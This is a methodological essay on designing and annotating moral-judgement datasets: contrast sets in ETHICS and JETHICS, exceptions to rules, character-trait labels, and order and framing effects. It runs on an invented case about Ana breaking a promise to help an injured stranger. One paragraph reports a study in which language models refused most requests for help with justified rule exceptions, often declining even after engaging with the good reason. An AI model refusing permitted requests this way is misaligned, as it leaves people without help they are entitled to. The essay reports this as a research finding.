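A contrast set is a group of similar examples in which a small edit changes the correct label. The guidelines for the commonsense part of *JETHICS* include the pair "going to the mortuary to laugh at a body" and "going to the mortuary to identify a body". They also tell writers to avoid words that give the answer away, such as "steal" and "lie". If every description of a bad act in a dataset contained such a word, a model could get the labels right from that word alone.

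Hendrycks and colleagues kept neighbouring examples similar in several ETHICS tasks by limiting how many characters could differ between them. In the deontology task, the dog-walking request stays the same while most of the excuse changes. They counted a model as correct only if it labelled every example in a related group correctly. Guessing scores 6.3 per cent under this rule because the model must get four two-way labels right.

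The number of changed characters is a poor guide to moral importance. A single letter separates "Ana stopped for an injured stranger" from "Ana stopped for an insured stranger", and it removes her whole excuse. For annotation, it is more useful to choose edits that each affect a different part of the judgement:

| Original detail | Edited detail | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ana promised to drive Ben | Ana said she might drive Ben | Whether she had a duty |
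| The stranger is injured | The stranger is bored | Whether there is an excuse |
| Ben has a job interview | Ben has a haircut | How much the promise weighs |
| Nobody else is there | A nurse is already helping | Whether the excuse is strong enough |

If annotators condemn Ana equally whether Ben has an interview or a haircut, they probably aren't weighing anything. They may hold that promises have no exceptions, or they may not have read the story carefully.

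### A sequence of questions about Ana

A researcher can also ask about each part of the judgement directly. Elena and Farid, two invented annotators, both conclude that Ana was permitted to stay:

| Question | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ana have a duty to drive Ben that afternoon? | No, offering a lift doesn't cover emergencies | Yes |
| What kind of duty was it? | Not asked | Keeping a promise |
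| Does the stranger's injury bear on that duty? | Not asked | Yes |
| Is it a strong enough reason to break the promise? | Not asked | Yes |
| What was the status of staying? | Permitted but not required | Permitted but not required |
| Does Ana still owe Ben anything? | No | Yes, an apology and help getting a new date |

Their verdicts match, but they disagree about what Ana promised. Farid thinks she broke a promise for a good reason, while Elena thinks the promise had lapsed. If the researcher added that Ben will lose his home unless he gets the job, Farid would have to weigh the claims again and might answer "forbidden", whereas Elena would have no obvious reason to change her mind. A model trained only on their shared verdict could not learn that their answers might diverge in this way.

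A strong enough excuse shows only that staying wasn't forbidden. To find out why some annotators call staying required and others call it optional, the researcher must also ask whether Ana had a duty to the stranger. Ross writes of being "morally obliged to break" a promise in order to relieve someone's distress, and on that view Ana would have been wrong to drive on.

A program can flag inconsistent answers, such as "the excuse isn't strong enough" followed by "permitted". It shouldn't change the verdict, since people's direct judgements often differ from what their answers about features imply.

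### When people allow exceptions

In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) assembled MoralExceptQA, the best-known dataset on exceptions, from psychology experiments with American participants. It has 148 short stories about breaking one of three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp.

People's answers varied widely between cases under the same rule. Only 4 of 86 people would let someone with a flight in three hours skip the line, but 76 of 86 would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar do so. In the property stories, a stranger asks Hank to damage his neighbour's property. Only 2 of 60 people thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 52 of 60 thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill his son. Whether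 annotators accept a rule is therefore a poor predictor of how they will judge a case that falls under it.

The researchers invented the pool rule so that participants couldn't already know its exceptions. In some stories the rule protects children's art from splashes, and in others it protects an art class from noise. When the rule protected the art, 19 of 60 people would allow a jump by a small girl who makes little noise but a big splash. When it prevented noise, 70 per cent would allow a girl to jump in to escape a bee.

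Jin and colleagues describe such judgements in three steps: asking what the rule is for, whether breaking it is acceptable given that purpose, and what else is at stake. The small girl's splash defeats the rule's purpose, while the bee is something else at stake. The steps come from theories that base morality on what the people affected could agree to, not from Ross, but they fit promises fairly well. Elena is in effect considering what Ana's promise was for, and Farid what else was at stake.

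They reduced the answers for each story to the majority's yes or no. Both stories got the label "no" when 19 of 60 people would allow the splash and 4 of 86 would let the traveller skip the line, although the splash is far more controversial. A model's score on these labels therefore doesn't show how well it predicts how divided people are. Taking a 2022 language model through the steps raised its score from 54 to 64 out of 100, but the average gap between its probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes stayed at 0.38. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related problem in work on the Moral Machine, a large survey about accidents involving self-driving cars. Models gave almost deterministic answers to questions on which people's answers were more graded.

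*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how far extra context moved language models towards breaking a rule. For promises, the average shift was about 0.13 whether the context concerned consequences, emotions or relationships. For cheating, context about consequences had almost no effect (0.004). These results are about models, but they are a reason not to assume that findings about queues or swimming pools carry over to promises.

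A model can also identify an exception to a rule without acting on it. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked models for help in getting around rules that people had good reason to break, for example because the rule was unjust or the case was a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of the requests. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule and declined anyway. A refusal isn't necessarily a judgement that the rule holds, so a researcher shouldn't treat it as a label of "forbidden".

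### Where annotators misread the question

Unless the question is worded as "morally permitted", some annotators will take "permitted" to mean "legal". Breaking a promise to give a friend a lift is rarely against the law, so they may answer "permitted" without considering whether it is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if the law allowed a machine to kill a five-year-old girl scouting for the Taliban, it wouldn't follow that the machine should.

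Telling annotators to ignore the law completely would go too far. Ross thought people usually have some duty to obey it, partly out of gratitude for its benefits and partly because living in a country implies a promise to do so. If the law required drivers to help injured people, Ana would have another reason to stay. Machidon and colleagues told their annotators to judge ethics, not legality or etiquette, unless these were directly relevant, which seems about right.

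"Reasonable" is harder to define, because annotators may take it to mean "understandable". For the justice items in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues counted a justification as reasonable if annotators could easily imagine an ordinary, reasonable person giving it. When they tested the language model GPT-3 on deontology, they asked whether most people would believe something was "reasonable or unreasonable to say". An excuse can meet both standards without releasing the person who gives it from a duty.

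Suppose the injured stranger Ana stopped to help turns out to be an actor covered in fake blood. Ross separates whether an act is right from whether the person is to blame for it, and holds that what is right depends on the real situation, including facts the person doesn't know. On his view, Ana should have driven Ben but isn't to blame for staying. An annotator asked whether her excuse was reasonable would probably say yes, and that answer wouldn't show that she should have driven him. It is clearer to ask "Did this release Ana from her promise?" and to ask about blame separately.

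Annotators also fill in exceptions that the researcher never wrote down. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. The label works because Hendrycks and colleagues assumed ordinary circumstances. That assumption doesn't help with Ana's case, because her case is about an emergency.

Even "Did Ana break her promise?" requires some interpretation. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that language models' judgements about whether someone has violated a rule depend on both the rule's wording and its purpose, and track human intuitions. An annotator who goes by the wording will say that Ana broke her promise, while one who goes by the purpose may say, like Elena, that the promise never covered emergencies. The researcher can settle this by including Ana's exact words in the story. If she told Ben "I'll be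 there whatever happens", it is harder for Elena to say that the promise had lapsed. If she said "I'll drive you unless something comes up", it is harder for Farid to say that she broke it.

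## Labelling virtue scenarios by traits of character

Two annotators can agree that Ana was permitted to stay and still have very different opinions of her. One may think she stayed because she couldn't bear to leave someone in pain, and the other may think she was glad of an excuse to avoid a long drive with Ben. This difference matters to a virtue ethicist because a virtue involves a person's reasons as well as her conduct. The question "Was it wrong?" doesn't reveal the difference, since both annotators would answer no. The researcher has to ask about Ana herself, and the answer is a trait attribution, a judgement that a person does or doesn't show a named character trait.

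### When judgements of act and character part

A separate question about character adds information to a question about the act, because people don't always think worse of whoever did the worse thing. In *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011) asked 68 students to compare two men who discover that their girlfriends have been unfaithful. John beats up his girlfriend, and Robert beats up his girlfriend's cat. The students answered on scales from 1 (definitely John) to 7 (definitely Robert). The average for which act was more immoral was 3.04, on John's side of the midpoint. The average for a set of questions about character, such as who was more sadistic, was 4.47, on Robert's side.

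Seeing the two men side by side might have encouraged the students to draw this contrast. So in a further study, 273 adults each read about only one of the men and rated either his act or his character from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning worse.

| | Beat up his girlfriend | Beat up her cat |
|---|---|---|
| How bad was the act? | 80.0 | 73.0 |
| How bad is his character? | 51.0 | 61.4 |

The same reversal appeared. However, the character questions covered only how sadistic and cruel the man was and whether he had normal human feelings. If they had also covered who was more dangerous to live with, John might well have been rated worse. The result is therefore about cruelty rather than character as a whole. An annotation protocol is limited in the same way, because it measures only the traits on its list.

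Another example of the split between judgements of acts and judgements of character has held up in a much larger sample. Karen gives mice tumours to test drugs for breast cancer, while Lisa shampoos gerbils and ties bows on them for wealthy customers. People judged Karen's acts more praiseworthy than Lisa's but thought Karen the worse person. Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2015), in *The Pipeline Project*, had other laboratories repeat this study and nine more, and it was one of six that met all their criteria for a successful replication. The original study had 79 participants, and the 12 replications had 3,016 in total (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016, *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects*).

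*When it takes a bad person to do the right thing* (Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum, 2013) reports the closest parallel to Ana's case. Participants thought it morally correct to throw a dying man overboard to stop a lifeboat from sinking, but thought less of the person who did it. Ana's choice was less drastic, but it was also defensible and made at another person's expense. Annotators could easily think both that she was right to stay and that they wouldn't want to depend on her for a lift.

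Small details can also affect judgements of character far more than they affect anyone's welfare. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked 81 adults to choose between two candidates for chief executive, one of whom wanted $2 million a year and the other $1 million plus a $40,000 signing bonus. People preferred the cheaper candidate when the bonus was cash, but preferred to pay the extra million when it was a marble table engraved with the cheaper candidate's portrait. In Ana's case, a text message to Ben from the roadside wouldn't get him to his interview, but it might stop annotators from calling her inconsiderate. The researcher should decide whether Ana sends one and say so in the story either way.

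### How ETHICS collects traits

For the virtue task in ETHICS, a worker freely chose two traits and wrote a scenario to illustrate each, keeping the wording of the two nearly identical. In one published pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and either holds the door with his foot or presses the button to close it. Different workers then wrote further traits that the character doesn't show. Three more workers judged ten candidate traits for each scenario: the intended one, the one from the twin scenario and eight random ones. Hendrycks and colleagues kept a trait only if all three agreed about it, and ended up with five traits per scenario and almost 40,000 scenario-trait pairs.

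Each pair of scenario and trait has its own yes-or-no label because traits don't exclude one another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of someone who rescues a drowning child without expecting payment, which shows bravery, compassion and selflessness. An annotator who had to pick one of these would leave out two correct answers, and two annotators who agreed that all three applied might pick different ones.

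The false traits determine how hard the task is. Suppose "compassionate" is the right answer for Ana. If the other options are "greedy", "vain", "boastful" and "stingy", anyone can find it without thinking much about the story. If they are "kind", "caring", "gentle" and "selfless", the task is very hard, but only because most of the supposedly false traits are arguably true. A good false trait is relevant to the story, but the story clearly rules it out. The twin scenario is a useful source of such traits. If Ana drives past the stranger in the other version, "callous" fits that version and not this one.

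Even a trait that three people reject may not be clearly false. In one scenario, Eric sees a man running towards him and closes the lift door. The options are "polite", "rude", "mad", "shy" and "fearful". The intended answer is evidently "rude", but Eric could well be frightened.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave credit for a scenario only if all five of its traits were labelled correctly, much as they scored groups of labels in the deontology task. If one of the five traits is true, a model that always answers "no" gets 80 per cent of the scenario-trait pairs right but none of the scenarios. A model that guesses "yes" a fifth of the time gets a whole scenario right with probability 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 8.2 per cent, which matches the random baseline in the paper. The Japanese version, *JETHICS*, has a baseline of 3.1 per cent, which matches guessing "yes" half the time (0.5⁵).

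This rule makes scores look low. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 44.5 per cent on the virtue task in *JETHICS* and 94.3 per cent on commonsense morality, where each item needs only one answer. If its errors on the five traits were independent, 44.5 per cent would correspond to about 85 per cent accuracy on each trait, since 0.85⁵ is about 0.44. Most of the gap could therefore come from the scoring.

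### Too little, too much or about right

Annotators can also name the traits themselves. *Interpretation modeling* (Allein, Truşcă and Moens, 2023) uses this approach for origamIM, a dataset of 2,018 sentences from a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. At least five crowdworkers read each sentence and decided whether the writer was implying something about the character of a person mentioned in it. If so, they described the trait in their own words and marked whether society regards it as good or bad.

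They then placed the trait in a scheme taken from Aristotle, who held that a virtue lies between two vices, one of deficiency and one of excess. The scheme covers ten areas of life, including these:

| Area | Deficiency | Virtue | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and fear | Cowardice | Courage | Rashness |
| Anger | Spiritlessness | Gentleness | Wrathfulness |
| Ambition | Lack of ambition | Proper ambition | Over-ambition |
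| Pleasure and pain of others | Contentiousness | Agreeableness | Flattery |

Before starting, workers took a test that explained the scheme and asked them to classify the behaviour described in ten sentences, one for each area. They needed nine correct answers to pass.

The scheme separates criticisms that a good-or-bad label would merge. Two annotators might both mark Ana down, but for opposite faults. One might think she was too timid to leave the stranger for even a minute to phone Ben, and the other that she was rash to move an injured man without any training.

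Despite the test, annotators often disagreed even about whether a trait was good or bad (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.354). They might disagree less about Ana, because these annotators had to work out what a stranger had implied in a single sentence, often on a divisive topic such as abortion, and then predict what society would think of the trait. Only 14 per cent of the sentences had all the annotators agreeing that the writer had passed judgement on someone.

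A more serious problem is that the ten areas leave out the traits Ana's case is mostly about. Truthfulness in this scheme concerns honesty about oneself, so unreliability has no obvious place. The nearest place for compassion is the pleasure and pain of others, but the excess there is flattery, and staying too long with an injured stranger is not flattery. A researcher using the scheme would have to add rows for care and for keeping one's word.

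### One afternoon is thin evidence

Some philosophers doubt that people have lasting traits of this kind. Around 2000, Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that social psychology had undermined the idea of character on which virtue ethics depends, an objection known as the situationist challenge. One of their main examples was a 1973 experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who weren't in a hurry, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who were running late. Doris argued that if a few minutes' delay matters that much, a broad trait such as compassion explains little of what people do. Harman went further and suggested that character traits, as people ordinarily think of them, may not exist.

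Virtue ethicists reply that they never expected most people to be virtuous, so it doesn't surprise them that most of the hurried students walked past. They also point out that the students' reasons matter, and one who hurried on may have been thinking of the people waiting for him. Ana faced the same conflict and chose to help. The experiment also tested each student only once, so it can't show how consistent any of them was.

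People's average behaviour over many occasions can be consistent even when their behaviour on any two occasions is only weakly correlated. Suppose that people's helpfulness on one occasion correlates at only 0.2 with their helpfulness on another. By a standard formula, their average over k occasions then correlates with their average over k others at 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1)), which is 0.56 for five occasions and 0.71 for ten. This seems a good answer to Harman's stronger claim, though a single act is still weak evidence about a person.

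Annotators can answer "Did Ana show compassion that afternoon?" without settling whether people have lasting traits. A single story doesn't contain enough information to answer "Is Ana a compassionate person?", so a researcher who needs that kind of label should describe several episodes from her life and vary the circumstances. Five stories in which she helps people on her days off wouldn't show whether she helps when someone is waiting for her elsewhere.

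Further episodes can also change how annotators interpret the original one. Schweinsberg (2015) reports a study in which people rated a furniture company from 1 (bad and immoral) to 9 (good and moral). In the replications, the company scored 5.75 if it had given $200,000 to cancer research, but 3.59 if it had then spent $2 million advertising the gift. A company that had given nothing scored 5.23. A person who posts a video of herself helping a stranger would probably get a similar reaction.

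Annotators need the option "not enough evidence" for each trait, however many episodes the story has. Without it, a "no" for courage could mean either that the character lacks courage or that nothing in the story required it.

### Problems with trait words

Many trait words overlap. If one annotator calls a character kind and another calls her caring, a program will record a disagreement where there probably isn't one. Researchers can avoid this by giving annotators a fixed list of trait words with definitions, such as "compassionate: notices that someone is suffering and tries to relieve it". To build the list, they can have a small group describe the characters freely and then merge the words that the group uses interchangeably. A fixed list can omit a trait that matters, so a box for other answers is useful.

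Trait words also mix description with evaluation. "Persistent" and "stubborn" can describe the same conduct, but one is praise and the other is criticism. If one annotator calls Ana soft-hearted and another calls her a soft touch, they may agree about what she is like and disagree only about whether it is good to be that way. It helps to ask annotators for a fairly neutral description, such as "puts a stranger's distress before her own plans", and then ask separately whether this is good or bad. Allein and colleagues separated the two questions, but for the second they asked for society's view rather than the annotator's own.

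Cultures differ in which virtues they recognise and in which acts they take as signs of them. In another of the studies that Schweinsberg and colleagues repeated, Americans thought worse of a customer who left a full tip in pennies than of one who left less money in notes. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations in the United States, but the effect was reversed in the Netherlands, at −0.46. Schweinsberg and colleagues suggest that tipping customs may explain the reversal. If so, the Dutch participants may value generosity and respect as much as the Americans do but see different acts as disrespectful.

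Translating an English list of traits would be risky. For *JETHICS*, workers wrote their own list in Japanese. It includes *koshi ga hikui*, which *JETHICS* translates as "being humble". The phrase literally means having a low waist, as in a bow, and suggests courtesy towards others as much as a modest opinion of oneself. Researchers who work in several countries should have local people compile and define each list, and report the results for each country before combining them.

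### Scoring the traits that two annotators give Ana

Suppose that two annotators, Gita and Hugo, judge Ana on five traits:

| Did Ana show that she is ... | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate? | Yes | Yes |
| Responsible? | Yes | No |
| Unreliable? | No | Yes |
| Brave? | Not enough evidence | No |
| Selfish? | No | No |

The Jaccard index measures how much two sets overlap. Here it is the number of traits that both annotators attribute to Ana, divided by the number that at least one of them attributes to her. Gita chose "compassionate" and "responsible", and Hugo chose "compassionate" and "unreliable". They share one trait out of three, so the index is 1/3, or about 0.33. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

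A simpler measure would be the share of traits that either both annotators or neither attributed to Ana, which is three out of five, or 60 per cent. But if the researcher added "greedy", "vain", "witty", "stingy" and "boastful" to the list, and neither annotator chose any of them, this figure would rise to 80 per cent. The Jaccard index would stay at 0.33, because it excludes traits that neither annotator chose.

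The index doesn't correct for chance, however. If Gita and Hugo had each picked two of the five traits at random, their average index would have been 0.30, so 0.33 is hardly evidence of agreement. With ten traits, the chance level would be 0.14, so researchers shouldn't compare scores from lists of different lengths. The index also treats "no" and "not enough evidence" alike. It is undefined when neither annotator chooses any trait, so researchers need a rule for that case in advance.

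A low score is a reason to check how annotators understood the trait words before concluding that they disagree about Ana. Gita may have called her responsible because she took charge in an emergency, while Hugo may have thought that a responsible person keeps her commitments. The researcher could drop "responsible" and define "unreliable" as "often fails to do what she has said she will do". One broken promise can't show that, so Hugo might change his answer to "not enough evidence". If he did, both sets would contain only "compassionate", and the index would be 1.

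If the researcher then adds that Ana twice forgot to collect Ben last month, Hugo will probably choose "unreliable" again. If Gita still doesn't, the definition makes it more likely that they disagree about Ana rather than about what the word means.

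## Writing the instructions and presenting the cases

Hugo may stop calling Ana unreliable once he reads a definition of the word, even though her story is the same. His answer can also depend on whether he judges her case alone or beside another, what he read just before it, and whether he answers by ticking a box or entering a number.

### What to put in the instructions

Ana's story doesn't say whether she could have phoned Ben. If one annotator assumes she had a phone and another assumes she left it at home, they are judging different situations. A simple rule covers most such gaps. Annotators should assume whatever is normally true and not invent unusual facts, and if the answer depends on something the story omits, they should choose "can't tell" and name the missing fact. Under this rule, Ana has a phone, because most people do, but the stranger isn't a doctor who can treat himself.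 If several annotators name the same missing fact, the researcher should add it to the story.

Annotators also need somewhere to record their views on law and etiquette. Suppose Ana parks illegally to reach the stranger and doesn't text Ben. If the moral question is the only one, an annotator who disapproves of either may mark Ana down on it. Two extra questions, "Did Ana break the law?" and "Was she rude?", let the annotator record these complaints separately. The annotator can still decide that leaving Ben without a message was morally wrong as well as rude.

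Definitions work best with examples of borderline cases. If a promise is "a commitment that someone can reasonably rely on", annotators will agree that "I'll drive you" counts and that "I might be free" doesn't. They may disagree about whether Ana made a promise if she only nodded when Ben asked for a lift. The researcher can settle this by stating that a nod counts, since Ben would stop looking for another driver. But when she wants annotators' own opinions, her examples should explain words without suggesting verdicts. If she illustrates "permitted" with a nurse who misses a wedding to treat a crash victim, she has largely told annotators how to judge Ana.

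A qualification test checks whether annotators have understood the instructions. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, Lemli and Landy (2025) asked people to compare cancer programmes, starting with a question that had only one sensible answer. One programme saved 78 per cent of patients and relieved a painful symptom, while the other saved 40 per cent and left them with the symptom. In the first study, 102 of 251 online workers failed this check, as did 123 of 249 in another. Lemli and Landy had called it a warm-up question, and they suspect that some people thought it wouldn't count. Researchers should therefore tell annotators that the qualification test counts.

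In an equivalent test item for Ana's story, Ben has already texted her that the interview is cancelled. Anyone who still thinks it would be better for everyone if she left the stranger and drove to Ben's house has probably misread something. The original story would make a bad test item because people can reasonably disagree about it, and a researcher who used it would hire only annotators who share her opinion.

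### Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement

The philosopher John Rawls saw the same danger. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he wanted to find reasonable moral principles by working out which ones fit the judgements of competent people. He defined competence by normal intelligence, knowledge of the facts, open-mindedness and sympathy for the interests at stake. He refused to define it by the verdicts people give or the principles they accept, because that would make the argument circular. He also set seven conditions for a considered judgement, and annotation meets only some of them.

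| Rawls's condition | A typical annotation task |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for the answer | Met, unless the researcher withholds pay for unusual answers |
| The judge doesn't gain from the answer | Met, unless she pays a bonus for matching the majority |
| The conflict is real, and preferably ordinary and not too difficult | Lifts and interviews are ordinary, but Ana doesn't exist |
| The judge has looked into the facts and heard from everyone concerned | The annotator reads a few sentences, and Ben never speaks |
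| The judge feels certain | Unknown, unless the researcher asks |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | Often fails for difficult cases |
| The judge isn't consciously applying ethical principles | Met for most opinions, but not for questions about a theory |

Rawls excluded hypothetical cases because he wanted people to judge problems they are familiar with and have had a chance to think about. His rule would exclude almost every moral dataset, but a story about a broken promise meets much of his aim, and more of it than a story about a runaway train. The researcher could also let each person in the story speak. If Ben explains in a sentence why he needs the job, some verdicts may change, but those verdicts would be better informed.

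The condition about agreement suits Rawls's project better than it suits most annotation. If a third of competent judges decided a case one way, a third decided it the opposite way and the rest didn't know, he would have set all their judgements aside. A psychologist who wants to know what people think of Ana would need to keep those judgements, because the split is her result.

Rawls excluded judgements that people reached by consciously applying principles, because such judgements can't test those principles. He did allow common-sense rules such as "promises ought to be kept". A researcher who wants both opinions and theory labels from the same annotators should therefore collect the opinions first, before teaching them about Ross. The theory labels can show what Ross's view implies about Ana, but they aren't evidence that his view is right.

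### Choice, rating and matching

Even well-instructed annotators give different answers to questions that ought to be equivalent. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Ana did better to stay or to drive, in a version where Ben has a 30 per cent chance of getting the job. In a choice task, the annotator picks one of the two acts. In a rating task, she scores each act, and the researcher compares the scores. In a matching task, the researcher leaves out the 30 per cent and asks what Ben's chance would have to be for the two acts to be equally right.

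If the annotator writes 60 per cent, she implies that 30 per cent is too low to justify driving, so the researcher infers that she favours staying. If she writes 10 per cent, the researcher infers that she favours driving. An annotator with a settled view should favour the same act in all three tasks.

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, tested this in six studies with 719 people in total. They used pairs of sacrificial dilemmas in which someone either directly kills a person to save many others or kills a person indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, to save a few. People favoured the direct killing more often in matching than in choice or rating. An earlier conference poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, covers five studies and gives the figures: the direct killing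 saved 100 people and the indirect one saved five.

Lemli and Landy used the same method for funding decisions about an invented cancer. One programme in each pair saved more patients, and the other spared patients a symptom such as migraines or mouth sores. Their analysis covered 413 people across three studies. The table shows the average share of pairs in which people favoured the option that saved more lives.

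| | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings, online workers (poster) | 60% | 53% | 92–93% |
| Killings, students tested twice (poster) | 54% | 52% | 86% |
| Cancer programmes, online workers | 57% | 62% | 85% |
| Cancer programmes, students tested twice | 46% | 42% | 59% |

Choice and rating gave similar results, but matching moved answers a long way towards the larger number of lives. "Reversal" slightly overstates most of this shift, since the average is above half in every task in three of the four rows, but many individual answers did reverse. Students in the cancer study did the two tasks about two weeks apart. Depending on the pair of programmes, 24 to 33 per cent switched to the more effective one in matching and 13 to 22 per cent switched the opposite way, so some of the switching was probably people changing their minds.

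Lemli and Landy explain the pattern by the kind of thinking each task encourages. In matching, people have to fill in a number, so they must work out how much suffering a given amount of survival is worth, whereas in choice and rating they can go by whatever feels most vivid. This is plausible, but the descriptions of the programmes always gave survival in figures and suffering in words. Matching may therefore favour whatever the researcher expresses as a number. A researcher could test this by giving suffering as a number instead and asking how many days of pain would make two programmes equal.

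Some matching questions also presuppose part of the answer. In the poster, one group judged whether it was right to kill one person directly to save 50, and on average accepted the killing in 4.0 of six stories. Another group stated how many lives would have to be saved to make the killing right, and their answers implied acceptance in 5.6 of the six. Someone who thinks that no number would be enough cannot answer this question truthfully, so researchers who use matching should offer "no number would do" as an answer.

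The task can also affect judgements that use duty labels. In *Forbidden, Permissible, or Required?*, a 2024 conference poster, Hamblen, Vazquez and colleagues asked 115 people how strongly they believed that each killing was forbidden, permissible or required. For all three categories, the task changed which killing they held the stronger belief about, and matching again produced the more utilitarian answers. The study measured strength of belief, so it doesn't show that an annotator who ticks "forbidden" in one format would tick "required" in another.

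Matching may suit utilitarian labels, because utilitarians think the number of lives should matter and people may neglect it in the other tasks. Matching is riskier for duty labels. Asking annotators what chance of a job would justify leaving the stranger already treats Ana's promise as something to trade off against other benefits, and some deontologists would object to the question itself.

### Showing cases alone or side by side

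In separate evaluation, each annotator judges one case without seeing the alternative. In joint evaluation, each annotator sees both cases together. In the poster by Landy and colleagues, the ranking of the two killings changed between these conditions. Separate groups gave the indirect killing a higher average rating for moral rightness (1.32, against 0.13 for the direct killing). People who saw both killings on one page rated the direct one slightly higher (0.59, against 0.50). The change between conditions was statistically significant, but the joint gap is so small that it is safer to conclude that a clear preference disappeared than that it reversed.

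The usual explanation is that some facts are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Readers can tell at once that killing someone with bare hands is horrible, but they can't easily tell whether saving 100 people is a lot for this kind of story until they read one in which five are saved. In Ana's case, "the stranger was frightened" makes sense on its own, but "Ben had a 30 per cent chance of the job" may mean little until the annotator sees a version with 80 per cent.

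Lemli and Landy found a weaker effect for the cancer programmes. People who rated the programmes one after another gave the more and less effective ones about equal scores, while people who saw them in pairs rated the more effective ones as more ethical. Rating a series already lets people compare programmes, so the difference might have been larger if each person had rated only one.

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017) found a larger change. They gave 300 people versions of the runaway-train problem and asked what they would do. One group could divert a train from three workers onto a track where it would kill one. Another could drop a man through a trapdoor in front of a train to save five. A third group faced both emergencies at once, with time to flip only one switch.

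| | Divert | Drop | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert case alone | 75.5% | – | 24.5% |
| Drop case alone | – | 41% | 59% |
| Both together | 18.1% | 45% | 37.2% |

We should expect some decline in diverting, because people who would accept either act can save more lives by dropping the man, but that can't explain all of it. If the groups were alike, at least 34.5 per cent of people (75.5 minus 41) would divert the train but refuse to drop the man. People who kept to those views should have diverted the train when they faced both emergencies, but only 18.1 per cent of respondents did.

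Barak-Corren and colleagues suggest that people who see both cases look for a principle they can put into words. "Save the most lives" favours dropping the man, and "do no harm" favours doing nothing. Diverting the train fits only the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, which few people can state. If so, joint evaluation may favour considerations that are easy to explain over ones that people hold but can't articulate, as well as making people more careful.

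This matters for pairwise comparisons of outcomes, which always show two outcomes together. Joint presentation seems acceptable there, because annotators need to see both outcomes to judge the difference between them. The choice is harder for duty and character. Ana met one stranger on one afternoon, and people usually judge conduct like hers without a second version for comparison. If annotators see a version in which Ana phones Ben beside one in which she doesn't, they will notice the phone call and may give it more weight than they otherwise would.

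### Order and wording

Cases that appear on separate screens can still affect one another. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics to rate two train cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for diverting the train was 3.2, on the good side of the midpoint, when that case came first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when it came after a case in which someone pushes or drops a man to his death.

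The order effect was about as large in philosophers as in everyone else, and no smaller in those who claimed expertise on these problems. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed order effects among philosophers. So hiring experts may help with questions about a theory, but it won't solve the problem of order effects.

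Asking people to think harder will not stop the order of the cases from affecting their judgements. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order effects were no smaller. The instruction did change their verdicts, since 39 per cent of them gave both train cases the same rating, compared with 54 per cent of the others. Adding "please reflect carefully" to the instructions may therefore change the labels without making them less biased.

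Order affects some cases much more than others. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, found that order mattered in one series of dilemmas, all of a single kind, but had no major effect in two other series. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of such experiments, concludes that judgements of clear cases are stable and that judgements of marginal ones shift. It finds signs that journals favour positive results, but concludes that the effect is probably real. It also suggests that earlier cases can make people stricter but not more lenient. The results from Schwitzgebel and Cushman don't quite fit that pattern, because people thought pushing or dropping the man was slightly less bad when they had already judged the diverted train. Ana's case is marginal, so a researcher should expect judgements of it to shift.

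A framing effect is a change in people's answers when the same facts are worded differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and other academics a story about a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200, while the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. They also used a similar story about a nuclear accident. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent chose it when they were described by how many would die. Among the other academics, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

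These people may not have been irrational. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that readers take such numbers as minimums, so that "200 people will be saved" means at least 200 and "400 people will die" means at least 400. If so, the two descriptions differ in meaning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second story each person read, but answers there were closer to an even split. Either way, the remedy for annotation is to give both numbers and say that they are exact.

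The disease problem is an extreme example. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on moral judgements about outcomes described in positive or negative terms. The average difference was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. At 0.22, a random person from one group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. The effect is small for a single answer, but if the wording of every story in a dataset shifts judgements in the same direction, collecting more labels won't remove the error.

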